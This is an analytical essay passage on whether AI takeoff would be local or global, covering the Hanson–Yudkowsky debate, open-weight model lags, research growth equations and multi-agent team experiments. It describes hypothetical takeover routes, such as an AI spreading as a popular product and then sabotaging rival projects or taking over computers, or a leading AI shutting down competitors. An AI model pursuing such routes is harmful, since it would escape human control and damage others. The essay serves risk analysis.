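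Hall had expected something similar. According to prhodes's summary of "Engineering Utopia" in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, the first AGIs would be few and would buy from people what they couldn't make. As their numbers and knowledge grew, they would learn to make more of it and eventually trade only with one another. Each AI might depend on the others as much as ever, so the first half of premise 2 would still be true, but that dependence wouldn't give the AIs any reason to keep trading with people.

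Economists have a standard reason to expect trade even when one partner is worse at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, both halve the energy they use, the person from 20,000 joules to 10,000 and the AI from 20 to 10.

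But the AI has saved only 10 joules, and explaining what kind of video it wants may use more than that. If it could take the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. The gains from trade therefore protect people only if the AI can't or won't rob them. Even without robbery, people may not earn much. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines at first make human labour more valuable, because they do only the few jobs that suit them best. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can fall.

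People will be worth hiring for as long as people and AIs together produce more than they would separately. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* includes an estimate of perhaps a 30% chance of an unambiguously slow takeoff for one such reason alone, that AIs can only handle tasks up to a certain length. That length has been increasing, as the two-week translation shows.

Trade can also be a way for an AI to gain power. Tomasik found Hall's argument one of the more convincing against a sudden local takeoff, and noted that power-hungry people usually go to Wall Street or Silicon Valley instead of plotting in their basements. But he added that an AI could spread well by becoming a useful product that many people want to install. It could then try to sabotage rival projects or take over other computers. He found this route more plausible than rapid self-improvement.

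The best reason to think people would still matter to very fast AIs is that some things can't be done by thinking. Sotala conceded that an AI that wanted something manufactured might as well order it from humans. A commenter on his post, probably Tomasik since the comment links to his essay, calls this one of the strongest considerations against an explosive takeoff. The commenter argues that manufacturing and transport are slow enough to rule out a takeoff in minutes or days, and might stretch it over several decades if progress depends heavily on physical experiments. The delay would affect all AIs, whether they worked together or alone, so it bears more on how fast a takeoff would be than on whether one AI could get ahead.

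The length of the delay would depend on how much of the work is physical. Suppose a research programme takes people five years, and a tenth of that time goes into building equipment and running experiments. If AIs did the rest a thousand times as fast, the programme would take about six months, nearly all of it physical work. That is still quick enough for a hard takeoff. If half of the five years went into physical work, the AIs would need two and a half years. They could shorten that by running experiments side by side or in simulation, and by building faster factories, though the existing economy would have to build the first of those factories.

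## How quickly one developer's advances reach the others

An AI developer can depend on its suppliers and still get far ahead of its competitors, so premise 2 also requires that one developer's discoveries help the others before long. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for a month in 2008, and near the end Hanson called locality "the real sticking point".

### Many small insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. It plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince anyone that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

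The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could show an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

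If progress comes in many small pieces, each project is likely to find only a small share of them and can't easily keep that share to itself. According to Hanson, competitors stay close if information leaks, if they share standards or if they need inputs from one another, but the leader gets further ahead if a design depends on a few crucial choices. He thought history was moving in the right direction, toward less one-sided gains. No trace seems to remain of any form of life on Earth other than ours, but the gains from farming and industry were shared much more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily.

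Hanson also considered an AI that gains twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its effectiveness and so helps it find the next. Together they would make it about a million times as effective (2²⁰). Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough, because an AI would need roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person to take over a world of billions of people. One project would therefore need about 33 such insights before anyone else found or copied them.

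The calculation of 33 doublings starts with an AI equal to one person. If a developer can run a million copies of a human-level AI, and a million copies are worth a million people, it needs only about 13 more doublings. That would still take a long run of discoveries that other developers don't have, but it is much less far-fetched than 33 doublings.

### Gains that stay inside one project

Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on Hanson's list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought low recursivity explained why Engelbart had failed. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but it had to buy its chips and electricity from companies whose products it couldn't improve. A project that produced all three itself could apply every gain to the next round of improvements.

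Yudkowsky also expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, their later thoughts about apples are in effect written in different languages. This is a problem even if both run the same code, and in 2008 almost every AI project had its own design. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to pass on, since changing your own program is much easier than adapting the change for someone else's.

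AIs might overcome this barrier once they understood how AIs work in general. But Yudkowsky thought that AIs with that much understanding could do their own AI research, so a hard takeoff would probably have started by then.

Yudkowsky argued that a race becomes less stable when each gain speeds up the search for the next one, even if everybody starts level. He illustrated this with computer emulations of human researchers running at ten thousand times human speed, though he didn't expect this exact future. If one country finds a way to make them think 50% faster and keeps it for fifty minutes, its researchers gain almost a year of thinking time. Two more such improvements in that time would make them about 3.4 times as fast as before (1.5³).

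Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of styles, as when people tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As developers learn what works, popular approaches become standards, and competitors make smaller changes that others can use. He expected AI to follow this pattern because an AI would need vast accumulated knowledge, and someone starting from scratch would rarely beat a group that shared it.

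Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs traded every improvement, they couldn't install the improvements in human brains. People would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology while all its neighbours do. So advances could spread well enough among AIs to make premise 2 true and still leave humanity far behind.

### Lumpy discoveries and lumpy tasks

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Innovation is lumpy if single discoveries account for a large share of progress. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do many of them together because dividing them up would be much less efficient. Hanson's earlier argument was about innovation, while Drexler's case for separate AI services was about tasks.

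Hanson compares the fear of one giant AI with an old fear about companies. Marx and Engels predicted that each industry would end up with a monopolist, and that a few huge firms would then run everything. Economists have since studied when a firm should make something itself rather than buy it. Firms tend to make things that need close coordination with their main decisions or are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so most scholars don't expect even unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson suggests that people worried about large AI firms should remove the advantages that size brings in the technology industry, such as patent pools and the fixed cost of complying with regulations.

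Rohin Shah, one of the critics Hanson quotes, argued that in deep learning a single system trained from end to end usually works better than a structured one. The rise of foundation models shows that Shah was closer to the truth about tasks, which turned out to be lumpier than Hanson expected. But several developers have built such models, often within months of one another, so the innovations don't seem to have been lumpy enough to leave one developer alone in the lead.

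### Two extremes

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to locality by asking why the leading economy doesn't keep pulling further ahead if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees, by contrast, fell further behind humans because the genes that improved early humans' brains never reached them.

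Yudkowsky then described an extremely local takeoff and an extremely global one. In the local case, a few secretive projects have incompatible AIs, and one makes a basic improvement the others don't know about. Its lead may be only seven days, but its AI improves enough in that time to shut down its competitors or restrict their growth. In the global case, many similar AIs trade improvements, and each gets most of its progress from the others. A developer earns more by selling a discovery than by keeping it. By the time one project has solved 90% of a major scientific problem, another has solved 88%.

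Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local case, mostly because he expected AIs to gain so much from improving themselves that other factors would hardly matter. But he had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Chess programs had improved faster once open-source developers shared their algorithms, and he now found the global case "not completely unthinkable". He also thought the two outcomes might be close enough that policy could determine which one happened.

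### How the predictions have done

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions in the debate against what had happened by 2023, and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Of the five predictions it treats as fairly easy to judge, two favored Yudkowsky. He had expected AI to arrive before brain emulations. He also had no faith in Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand, though Hanson thought it was promising.

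The other three favored Hanson, and they matter more for locality. Developers converged on neural networks, and mostly on one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text at many companies. Developers can also reuse one network's internal representations in another, and sometimes combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

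The third prediction was about computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, but AI progress since 2012 has needed more and more hardware. This makes it less likely that an unknown group with little hardware will leap ahead, though it is weaker evidence against a leap by a developer that already owns the largest data centres.

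Some commenters on the post thought Yudkowsky had been right about sharing. One pointed out that two language models can't improve each other by exchanging internal representations, and that the best anyone can do is train one on the other's outputs. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw away a surprising amount.

The commenters have a point about AIs swapping thoughts, but Hanson's conclusion still holds if researchers can learn what worked at another company and repeat it. If AIs take over the research, they can presumably also read a paper and rebuild its method, even if their weights differ. The evidence so far favors Hanson, but it comes from a period in which people have directed the research. Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens once an AI's own gains drive its progress.

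### The gap in 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how far behind followers are. The best models are usually closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days that open models take to reach a score the closed leaders had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

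Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds that the lag on its index of general capability has averaged four months since January 2026; it had earlier estimated three. For cybersecurity, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, so the longer figure could be more accurate.

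All these lags are under a year, even though open developers have had far smaller budgets. *What comes next with open models* says the gap has stayed between 6 and 18 months and calls this stability remarkable. This is good evidence that no developer can keep an advance to itself for long at the present pace. It doesn't show whether followers catch up by copying the leader or by making the same discoveries themselves, which will matter if the leader decides to make copying harder.

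### How advances travel

Important advances have spread between AI developers through published papers and through employees who changed companies. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Several people who had worked on those models left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Within a few years, Anthropic was one of OpenAI's closest competitors. Employees who move can also bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed.

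Distillation, which needs neither papers nor staff, involves sending a large number of questions to a stronger model and training one's own model on the answers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in 2026, and distillation from American models probably accounts for at most a small part of that. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distill their models into competing ones, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal.

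Distillation avoids the difficulty that Yudkowsky illustrated with the apple. Two models may represent apples quite differently inside, but both can process and produce English, so a developer can train one on text from the other. That developer still needs time to train its own model and access to the stronger one.

Some advantages may spread less easily. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from their own users. A competitor with few users can't collect the same feedback, and the better model will probably attract still more users. Hanson had listed this kind of cumulative advantage among the factors that widen the gaps between competitors.

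Public comparisons also leave out models that developers haven't released. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They didn't disclose which algorithms were affected or what methods they used. So the best models were ahead of anything a customer could use or distil. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that neither was very far ahead of the other.

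### What a three-month lag is worth

Whether a lag of three months is short depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *D* months and a follower reaches each level *L* months later. In those *L* months the leader has doubled *L*/*D* times, so its advantage is:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(*L*/*D*)

| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
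|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 8 times | about 8,000 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 64 times | about 67 million times |

The balance between competitors can change a lot even if their number stays the same. If nine of ten equally well-funded developers are three months behind the first, the leader's share of their total capability depends on how fast capability grows. If it doubles every six months, the leader has about 14%, not far from an equal share of 10%. If it doubles every month, the leader has 47%, nearly as much as the other nine combined. If it doubles every week, the leader has 99.9%.

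Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides real data for the formula. It uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI, of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. For closed models, this length has been doubling every 5.5 months. Open models are about 4.4 months behind, so the best closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. When the closed model can do a twelve-hour task, the open one can do a task of about seven hours.

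Mozilla also finds that the open models' limit has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's estimates of the gap have grown from three months to four, so this projection is unreliable.

The table also shows how fast capability would have to grow in Yudkowsky's seven-day example. If capability doubles every week, a seven-day lead is only a factor of two in capability. For the same lead to be a factor of a thousand, capability would have to double about every 17 hours.

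All these figures treat capability as a quantity that can double, but it isn't clear what a developer could do with eight times as much. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long may be decisive in some contests and only convenient in others. Unreleased models make the leader's advantage larger. If the leader uses each model privately for three months before releasing it, and followers release theirs immediately, a three-month lag between public releases means an actual lag of six months.

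### When the lag changes

The calculation assumes that the lag stays fixed. This is exactly right if developers are isolated and start with similar resources, so that each one's progress depends only on its own AI. The follower then reaches each stage three months after the leader, however quickly the stages pass. The fixed lag is why the follower fell so far behind in the fastest-growing case of Hoffman's model of AI projects. Yudkowsky pictured the race similarly.

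The lag shrinks if advances spread in the way Hanson described. If the leader sells access to its AI and everyone uses it for research, progress speeds up for everyone at once. A leader that started 1.4 times as capable as the others could keep that ratio even as the lag fell from three months to about four days, by which time capability would be doubling every week.

Some of the lag won't shrink, because a follower may have to wait for a data centre or for the leader to release something. Suppose that two weeks of the original three months are waiting and the rest is research that AI speeds up. When capability doubles weekly, the waiting alone puts the leader two doublings ahead, and the whole lag makes it about five times as capable as the follower. It would be about 8,000 times as capable if none of the lag shrank, and about 1.4 times if all of it shrank in proportion to the doubling time.

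The lag can also disappear if the leader is delayed. If it has to wait three months for new chips, a follower that was three months behind can catch up. A follower with more computing power may also go through the same stages faster, so it could overtake the leader.

The leading developer can lengthen the lag by keeping its advances secret, and it has more reason to do so when progress is faster. If capability doubles every six months, keeping an advance secret for a month gives the leader about 12% extra capability, and most companies would probably prefer the income from selling the advance. If capability doubles every week, a month of secrecy multiplies the leader's capability by twenty. Yudkowsky gave the extreme case of a discovery that leads to superintelligence within five seconds. Its owner wouldn't sell it even for a billion dollars, because keeping it secret for those five seconds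 would be worth far more. Sharing may therefore be most common when the lag matters least, so a record of rapid spread up to 2026 is weaker evidence that advances would also spread rapidly in a period when AI improves much faster.

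## How fast a community of AIs can improve as a whole

If advances spread quickly, no developer gets far ahead, but within months all of them together could still improve too much for society to adapt. Premise 3 of the community argument is that the community as a whole instead improves slowly enough for people to adapt. The best argument for this premise is that civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years without an explosion.

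### Civilisation as a self-improving system

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep learning library Keras, argued that most human intelligence lies outside individual brains, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions. He argued that someone with an excellent brain who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve very little, and that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. In his view, civilisation would need billions of brains and a very long time to build a superhuman AI. He thought that a single AI could not build its successor alone, just as a single person could not build the first one.

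Chollet also pointed out that self-improving systems are common. Robots help to make better robots, conquests pay for further conquests, and investors reinvest their returns. These are all recursive self-improvement in the broad sense Ord uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which includes loops that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor. Chollet argued that such systems don't explode because when one part improves, other parts become bottlenecks. His main example was science. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, while scientists needed ever longer training and worked in ever narrower fields. He concluded that progress is roughly linear and would remain so in the age of AI.

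Vinding borrowed the example of Intel as a self-improving superintelligence from Ramez Naam, who had made a similar argument in two blog posts in 2014. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, Naam called corporations "semi-autonomous super-human intelligences" and noted that they hadn't had a fast takeoff. He thought the nature of computation made one unlikely. For some problems, the work doubles with each item added, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. He saw a similar pattern in drug development, where progress has slowed despite much better technology.

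Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, praised Naam's two posts but disagreed with them. He compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which means multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely. That is fair, but one of Naam's arguments is definite enough to check. Naam suggested that designing a mind might get harder with the square of its intelligence. If so, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 1.41 times as intelligent as itself. Naam calculated only 70% because, as readers pointed out, he had divided by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying. His figure can't be right, because the AI could at least repeat what the team had done and build an AI as intelligent as itself.

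The corrected argument still supports a slow takeoff. If each generation has the same amount of time and starts from scratch, successive AIs have 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67 times the intelligence of the original team, and later ones never exceed 4 times. If each AI builds on the last one's work instead, intelligence keeps growing, but only linearly, as Chollet thought science did.

### Yudkowsky's reply

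Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. His simplest objection was that world GDP has grown exponentially, not linearly. People look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200. He added that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, as the ones in an investment portfolio and a nuclear weapon do.

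GDP has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's claim that all such progress is linear. Steady exponential growth can still be slow enough for society to adapt, but over the long run the growth rate itself has jumped twice. Hanson has estimated that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are too few for a reliable forecast, but neither came from one person or firm pulling away from everyone else, so a civilisation of many agents isn't inherently slow.

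Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He thought this disproved the general rule that no single system can get much further than civilisation has. He was right, but Go has fixed rules and unlimited free practice, while AI research requires experiments that take time and money.

Chollet considers civilisation powerful because it joins so many brains together, but Yudkowsky doubted that brains join together very well. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributed their loss to the low bandwidth of human speech. He also thought science had progressed so slowly in recent decades because bureaucracies hindered their own work, which he wouldn't expect "within a single unified agent".

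This is in some tension with another passage in the same reply, where Yudkowsky writes that it matters little whether a computing system is "a hundred agents or a single agency", provided that it pursues goals coherently as seen from outside. A hundred AIs may well improve as fast as one if they coordinate perfectly, but they will be slower if they repeat each other's experiments and wait for each other's approval. The size of that slowdown is a quantitative question.

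### Hall's 30,000 copies

Hall made an early attempt to quantify the growth of a community of AIs for the Foresight Institute. In his calculation, 30,000 AIs grow to the equivalent of about 5 billion people in a decade. He assumed that hardware and software would each improve at the rate of Moore's law. At 60% a year each, compounded continuously, the two together multiply the workforce by e^1.2, or 3.3, every year. His totals match this rate, because 5 billion divided by 30,000 is about 167,000, whose tenth root is 3.33.

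Hall calls this growth of "approximately 300% per year", but multiplying by 3.33 is an increase of 233%. A 300% increase would quadruple the workforce every year and produce about 31 billion human equivalents by the end of the decade. He probably meant that each year's total would be roughly 300% of the last. He also writes that each human equivalent would be doing 11 times as much programming after two years, which fits a yearly factor of 3.33 (3.33² ≈ 11), not 4.

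A more important oddity is that the workforce grows 167,000-fold while the rate of progress never changes. When Hall argued that an AI should trade instead of improving itself, he assumed that each researcher improves the software by 0.002% a year. If each AI did the same, 60,000 of them would improve the software twice as fast as 30,000. With hardware still improving by 60% a year, the workforce would then become infinite after about 14 months.

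Nothing becomes infinite, so that version of the model must break down somewhere. But Hall presented his steady growth as an upper bound, which holds only if 5 billion researchers raise capability by no larger a percentage each year than 30,000 did. He had reasons to expect growth below that bound: technologies tend to level off, the slowest-improving component holds back the rest, and new approaches take time to find. Whether these are enough to keep growth below the bound depends on how much progress additional researchers bring.

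### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

*dA/dt* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The level of software can be measured by how much work a given set of chips does with it. The exponent λ represents the parallel penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many workers make twice as much progress, but if it is 0.5, they make only 41% more. The exponent φ represents the effect of earlier progress on later progress. It is positive if better software makes the next discovery easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

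If φ is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* takes 52% longer than the one before (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), so even steady exponential progress needs a growing number of researchers. This is probably the best answer to Chollet and Naam. Intel's chips became vastly better, but that didn't give Intel proportionately more engineers. Its steady progress is about what one would expect of a loop that depends on people, so it is weak evidence about a loop that doesn't.

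When AIs do the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes:

*dA/dt* = *c* × *A*^(λ + φ)

The growth rate is *dA/dt* divided by *A*, so it is proportional to *A*^(λ + φ − 1). Growth speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. The table keeps φ at 0.4 and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

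| λ | λ + φ | Growth | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | slows down | 11 months | 7 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | stays steady | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | speeds up | 52 days | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1.4 | speeds up | 15 days | 1.9 years |

When λ is 0.8, the next thousandfold improvement takes only about nine months. But a hard takeoff doesn't require accelerating growth. If the first doubling took one week instead of six months, even the software in the top row would improve a thousandfold in 14 weeks, though each doubling would take longer than the last. Premise 3 therefore depends on a low starting speed as well as low exponents.

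Naam's squared difficulty also fits the equation, with λ at 1 and φ at −1. These exponents add up to zero, so growth is linear. He and Yudkowsky can therefore both accept that AIs will improve AIs, and disagree about the sum of the exponents.

### Where the number of agents matters

The equation counts total research labour, so one AI thinking at a thousand times human speed supplies as many hours of thought as a thousand AIs thinking at human speed. The number of agents matters only through λ, because separate workers may duplicate work, or have to wait for one another and explain things to one another. A million copies make about 63,000 times as much progress as one copy if λ is 0.8, but only a thousand times as much if λ is 0.5.

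Developers can't avoid the penalty by running a single extremely fast AI, because adding chips speeds up one copy only up to a point. To use a whole data centre, they have to run many copies. But they can organise the copies however they like, and they can use a single agent for any problem where it does better than a team.

Separate ownership can cause a larger loss. Suppose ten developers start with the same software, each own a tenth of the chips, and share nothing. If λ is 0.5, each progresses at about a third of the speed of one project that owned all the chips. If λ is 0.8, each progresses at about a sixth of that speed. A takeoff that would take the single project three months would take each developer about nine months if λ is 0.5, or nineteen months if λ is 0.8. Society could do a lot with the extra time, but the takeoff would still be far shorter than a soft takeoff, which might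 last decades.

If the ten developers published every result and divided the work among themselves, most of the delay would disappear, because they would in effect be one project. Yet premise 2 depends on this kind of sharing. The two premises are in tension because sharing makes it harder for any developer to get far ahead but also makes all of them faster.

### Computing power and experiments

The simple equation leaves out experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and if the stock of chips is fixed, running AI researchers leaves fewer chips for that training. Chollet claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but have the same computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might go fifty times as fast. He thought that giving today's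 researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

A fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold speed-up corresponds to an exponent of about 0.57 (1,000^0.57 ≈ 50). The loss is not a parallel penalty, since the researchers are faster, not more numerous. If φ is 0.4, the two exponents add to 0.97, just short of what acceleration requires. Yudkowsky offered his figure only to make a point, so it would be a mistake to rely on it. But someone could agree with him that AI would make research fifty times as fast and still expect growth on fixed hardware to slow gradually from there.

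However, hardware is unlikely to stay fixed, and more chips can run more AIs. In the slowing case in the table, where λ is 0.5, five doublings of software reduce the growth rate by 29%, and doubling the number of chips restores it. So in this case, growth stays steady if hardware doubles just once for every five doublings of software.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating progress. The estimates are about 50% for AI improving software, 65% for AI improving chip technology, and 80% for AI increasing chip production. The software loop has the lowest odds and also involves the least physical work, since new software can go straight into existing data centres while new chip factories take years to build.

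This makes the software loop the most worrying for anyone who relies on premise 3. If it is strong enough alone, a shortage of chips won't prevent AI from becoming very powerful very quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that safeguards that were adequate at the start could soon become insufficient, even without a sudden jump in ability. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. They based this on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further software research and the distance to the fundamental limits of efficiency. Nobody has measured any of the three for fully automated research, so the estimate is an informed judgment.

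Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the loops in one model. An advance in one research sector makes research in others more productive. Advances also raise output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite output. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

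The real economy would depart from the equations well before that point. Six years is also longer than a hard takeoff, although in explosive growth of this kind most of the change comes near the end of the period. The result is awkward for the community argument because the model has no dominant AI. The explosion comes from many sectors helping one another, which is close to what premise 1 describes.

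### Ideas that get harder to find

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't produced strong enough evidence for it. He points out that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that chips will run into physical limits. He also argues that capabilities often improve far more slowly than computing power. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to keep gaining rating points at a steady rate.

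The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is a calculation by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that by 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it had in the early 1970s. This seems to count against an intelligence explosion, but the same figures can also support one. During those years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so each doubling of research effort brought roughly five doublings of the technology. If each doubling of the technology had in turn doubled the research effort, as the growth equation assumes for AI, progress would have accelerated enormously.

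Adding transistors is different from adding researchers, though, and Thorstad's point about capabilities still applies. If a thousand times as much effective computing makes each AI only slightly more capable, a project will mostly gain more copies of about the same quality. The number of copies can still double along with the software, but the parallel penalty then applies to nearly all of the gain.

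Thorstad's strongest point is that better evidence is needed. In the table, a difference of 0.3 in λ is enough to change growth from slowing down to speeding up. Nobody knows λ or φ for automated AI research nearly that precisely, which is as much a problem for those who say that the risk is minimal as for those who expect an explosion.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Experiments with teams of AI agents offer some indirect evidence about the parallel penalty. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game and software engineering. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. Each team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as a single agent, so its members had to share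 that budget. The study is therefore a good test of whether a fixed amount of AI labour achieves more as one agent or as several.

If λ were 0.8, a team of four would achieve 24% less than one agent with the same total budget. The measured differences varied much more. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that exchanged messages directly did 9.2% better. On the planning game, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

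So the parallel penalty for AI agents depends on the task. Dividing the work can help when the parts are separate, but it can ruin the work when one agent has to keep the whole problem in mind. Agents in a team also have to compress what they know into messages, which uses tokens and loses information. AI research includes both kinds of work. Trying a thousand settings for a training run is easy to divide, but working out why a promising method fails may not be.

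Teams also amplified individual agents' mistakes, 17.2-fold when the agents worked independently and their results were simply combined, and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first. In the study, adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If this holds for stronger models, a developer with very capable AIs will gain less from organising them into teams. But the study's statistical model accounts for only 37% of the variation in performance. It is better at choosing the best arrangement for a task, which it did correctly in 87% of new cases.

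Anthropic had reported a much more favourable result in its 2025 post "How we built our multi-agent research system". One Claude model planned a search and gave parts of it to several others working at the same time. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, this team did 90.2% better than a single agent. However, the team probably used more tokens, since Anthropic found that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about fifteen times as many. In a related test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Some of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more thinking rather than from dividing up the work.

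*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens AI agents used when they developed applications in teams of different sizes. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then began to rise. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book about software projects, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who may need to talk rises much faster than the number of people, from 28 pairs in a group of eight to 3,160 in a group of eighty.

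If a job of fixed size divided perfectly, each agent's share would keep falling as more agents joined. The rise after eight shows that coordination was by then adding more work per agent than dividing the job saved. Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, since a developer in a hurry may be willing to pay for more tokens. Better organisation might also reduce the coordination needed, just as a company of ten thousand people doesn't have everyone talk to everyone else.

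### How much AI research AIs can do

In the growth equation, *L* rises in step with *A* only when AIs do essentially all of the research. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude did most or all of the work in only about 1% of the steps needed to develop its next version. By November it did so in more than 25%. If the steps all took the same time and Claude did a quarter of them instantly, the process would still take 75% as long as before. A tenfold speed-up would require AIs to take over at least 90% of the work. Progress can therefore look modest until automation is nearly complete and then increase very quickly.

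Inventing new methods may be among the last steps to be automated, and ten thousand copies of one model might not help much with it. If every copy tends to think of the same mediocre ideas, running more copies mostly repeats those ideas, so the parallel penalty is severe. A community of different models might do better, so diversity could make a takeoff faster.

Checking results could be another late step. A research project that relies on AI-written reports has to check them, and a thousand AIs can write reports much faster than people can read them. If only people can do the checking reliably, the number of checkers limits how fast the whole community can improve. Developers have a strong incentive to automate the checking too.

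## Whether many AIs would hold one another in check

A community of AIs that improves very quickly might still be safe for people if its members restrained one another. Premise 4 of the community argument is that they would, because they have different aims. If AI progress is fast, this is the main premise left to rely on.

### The case for checks

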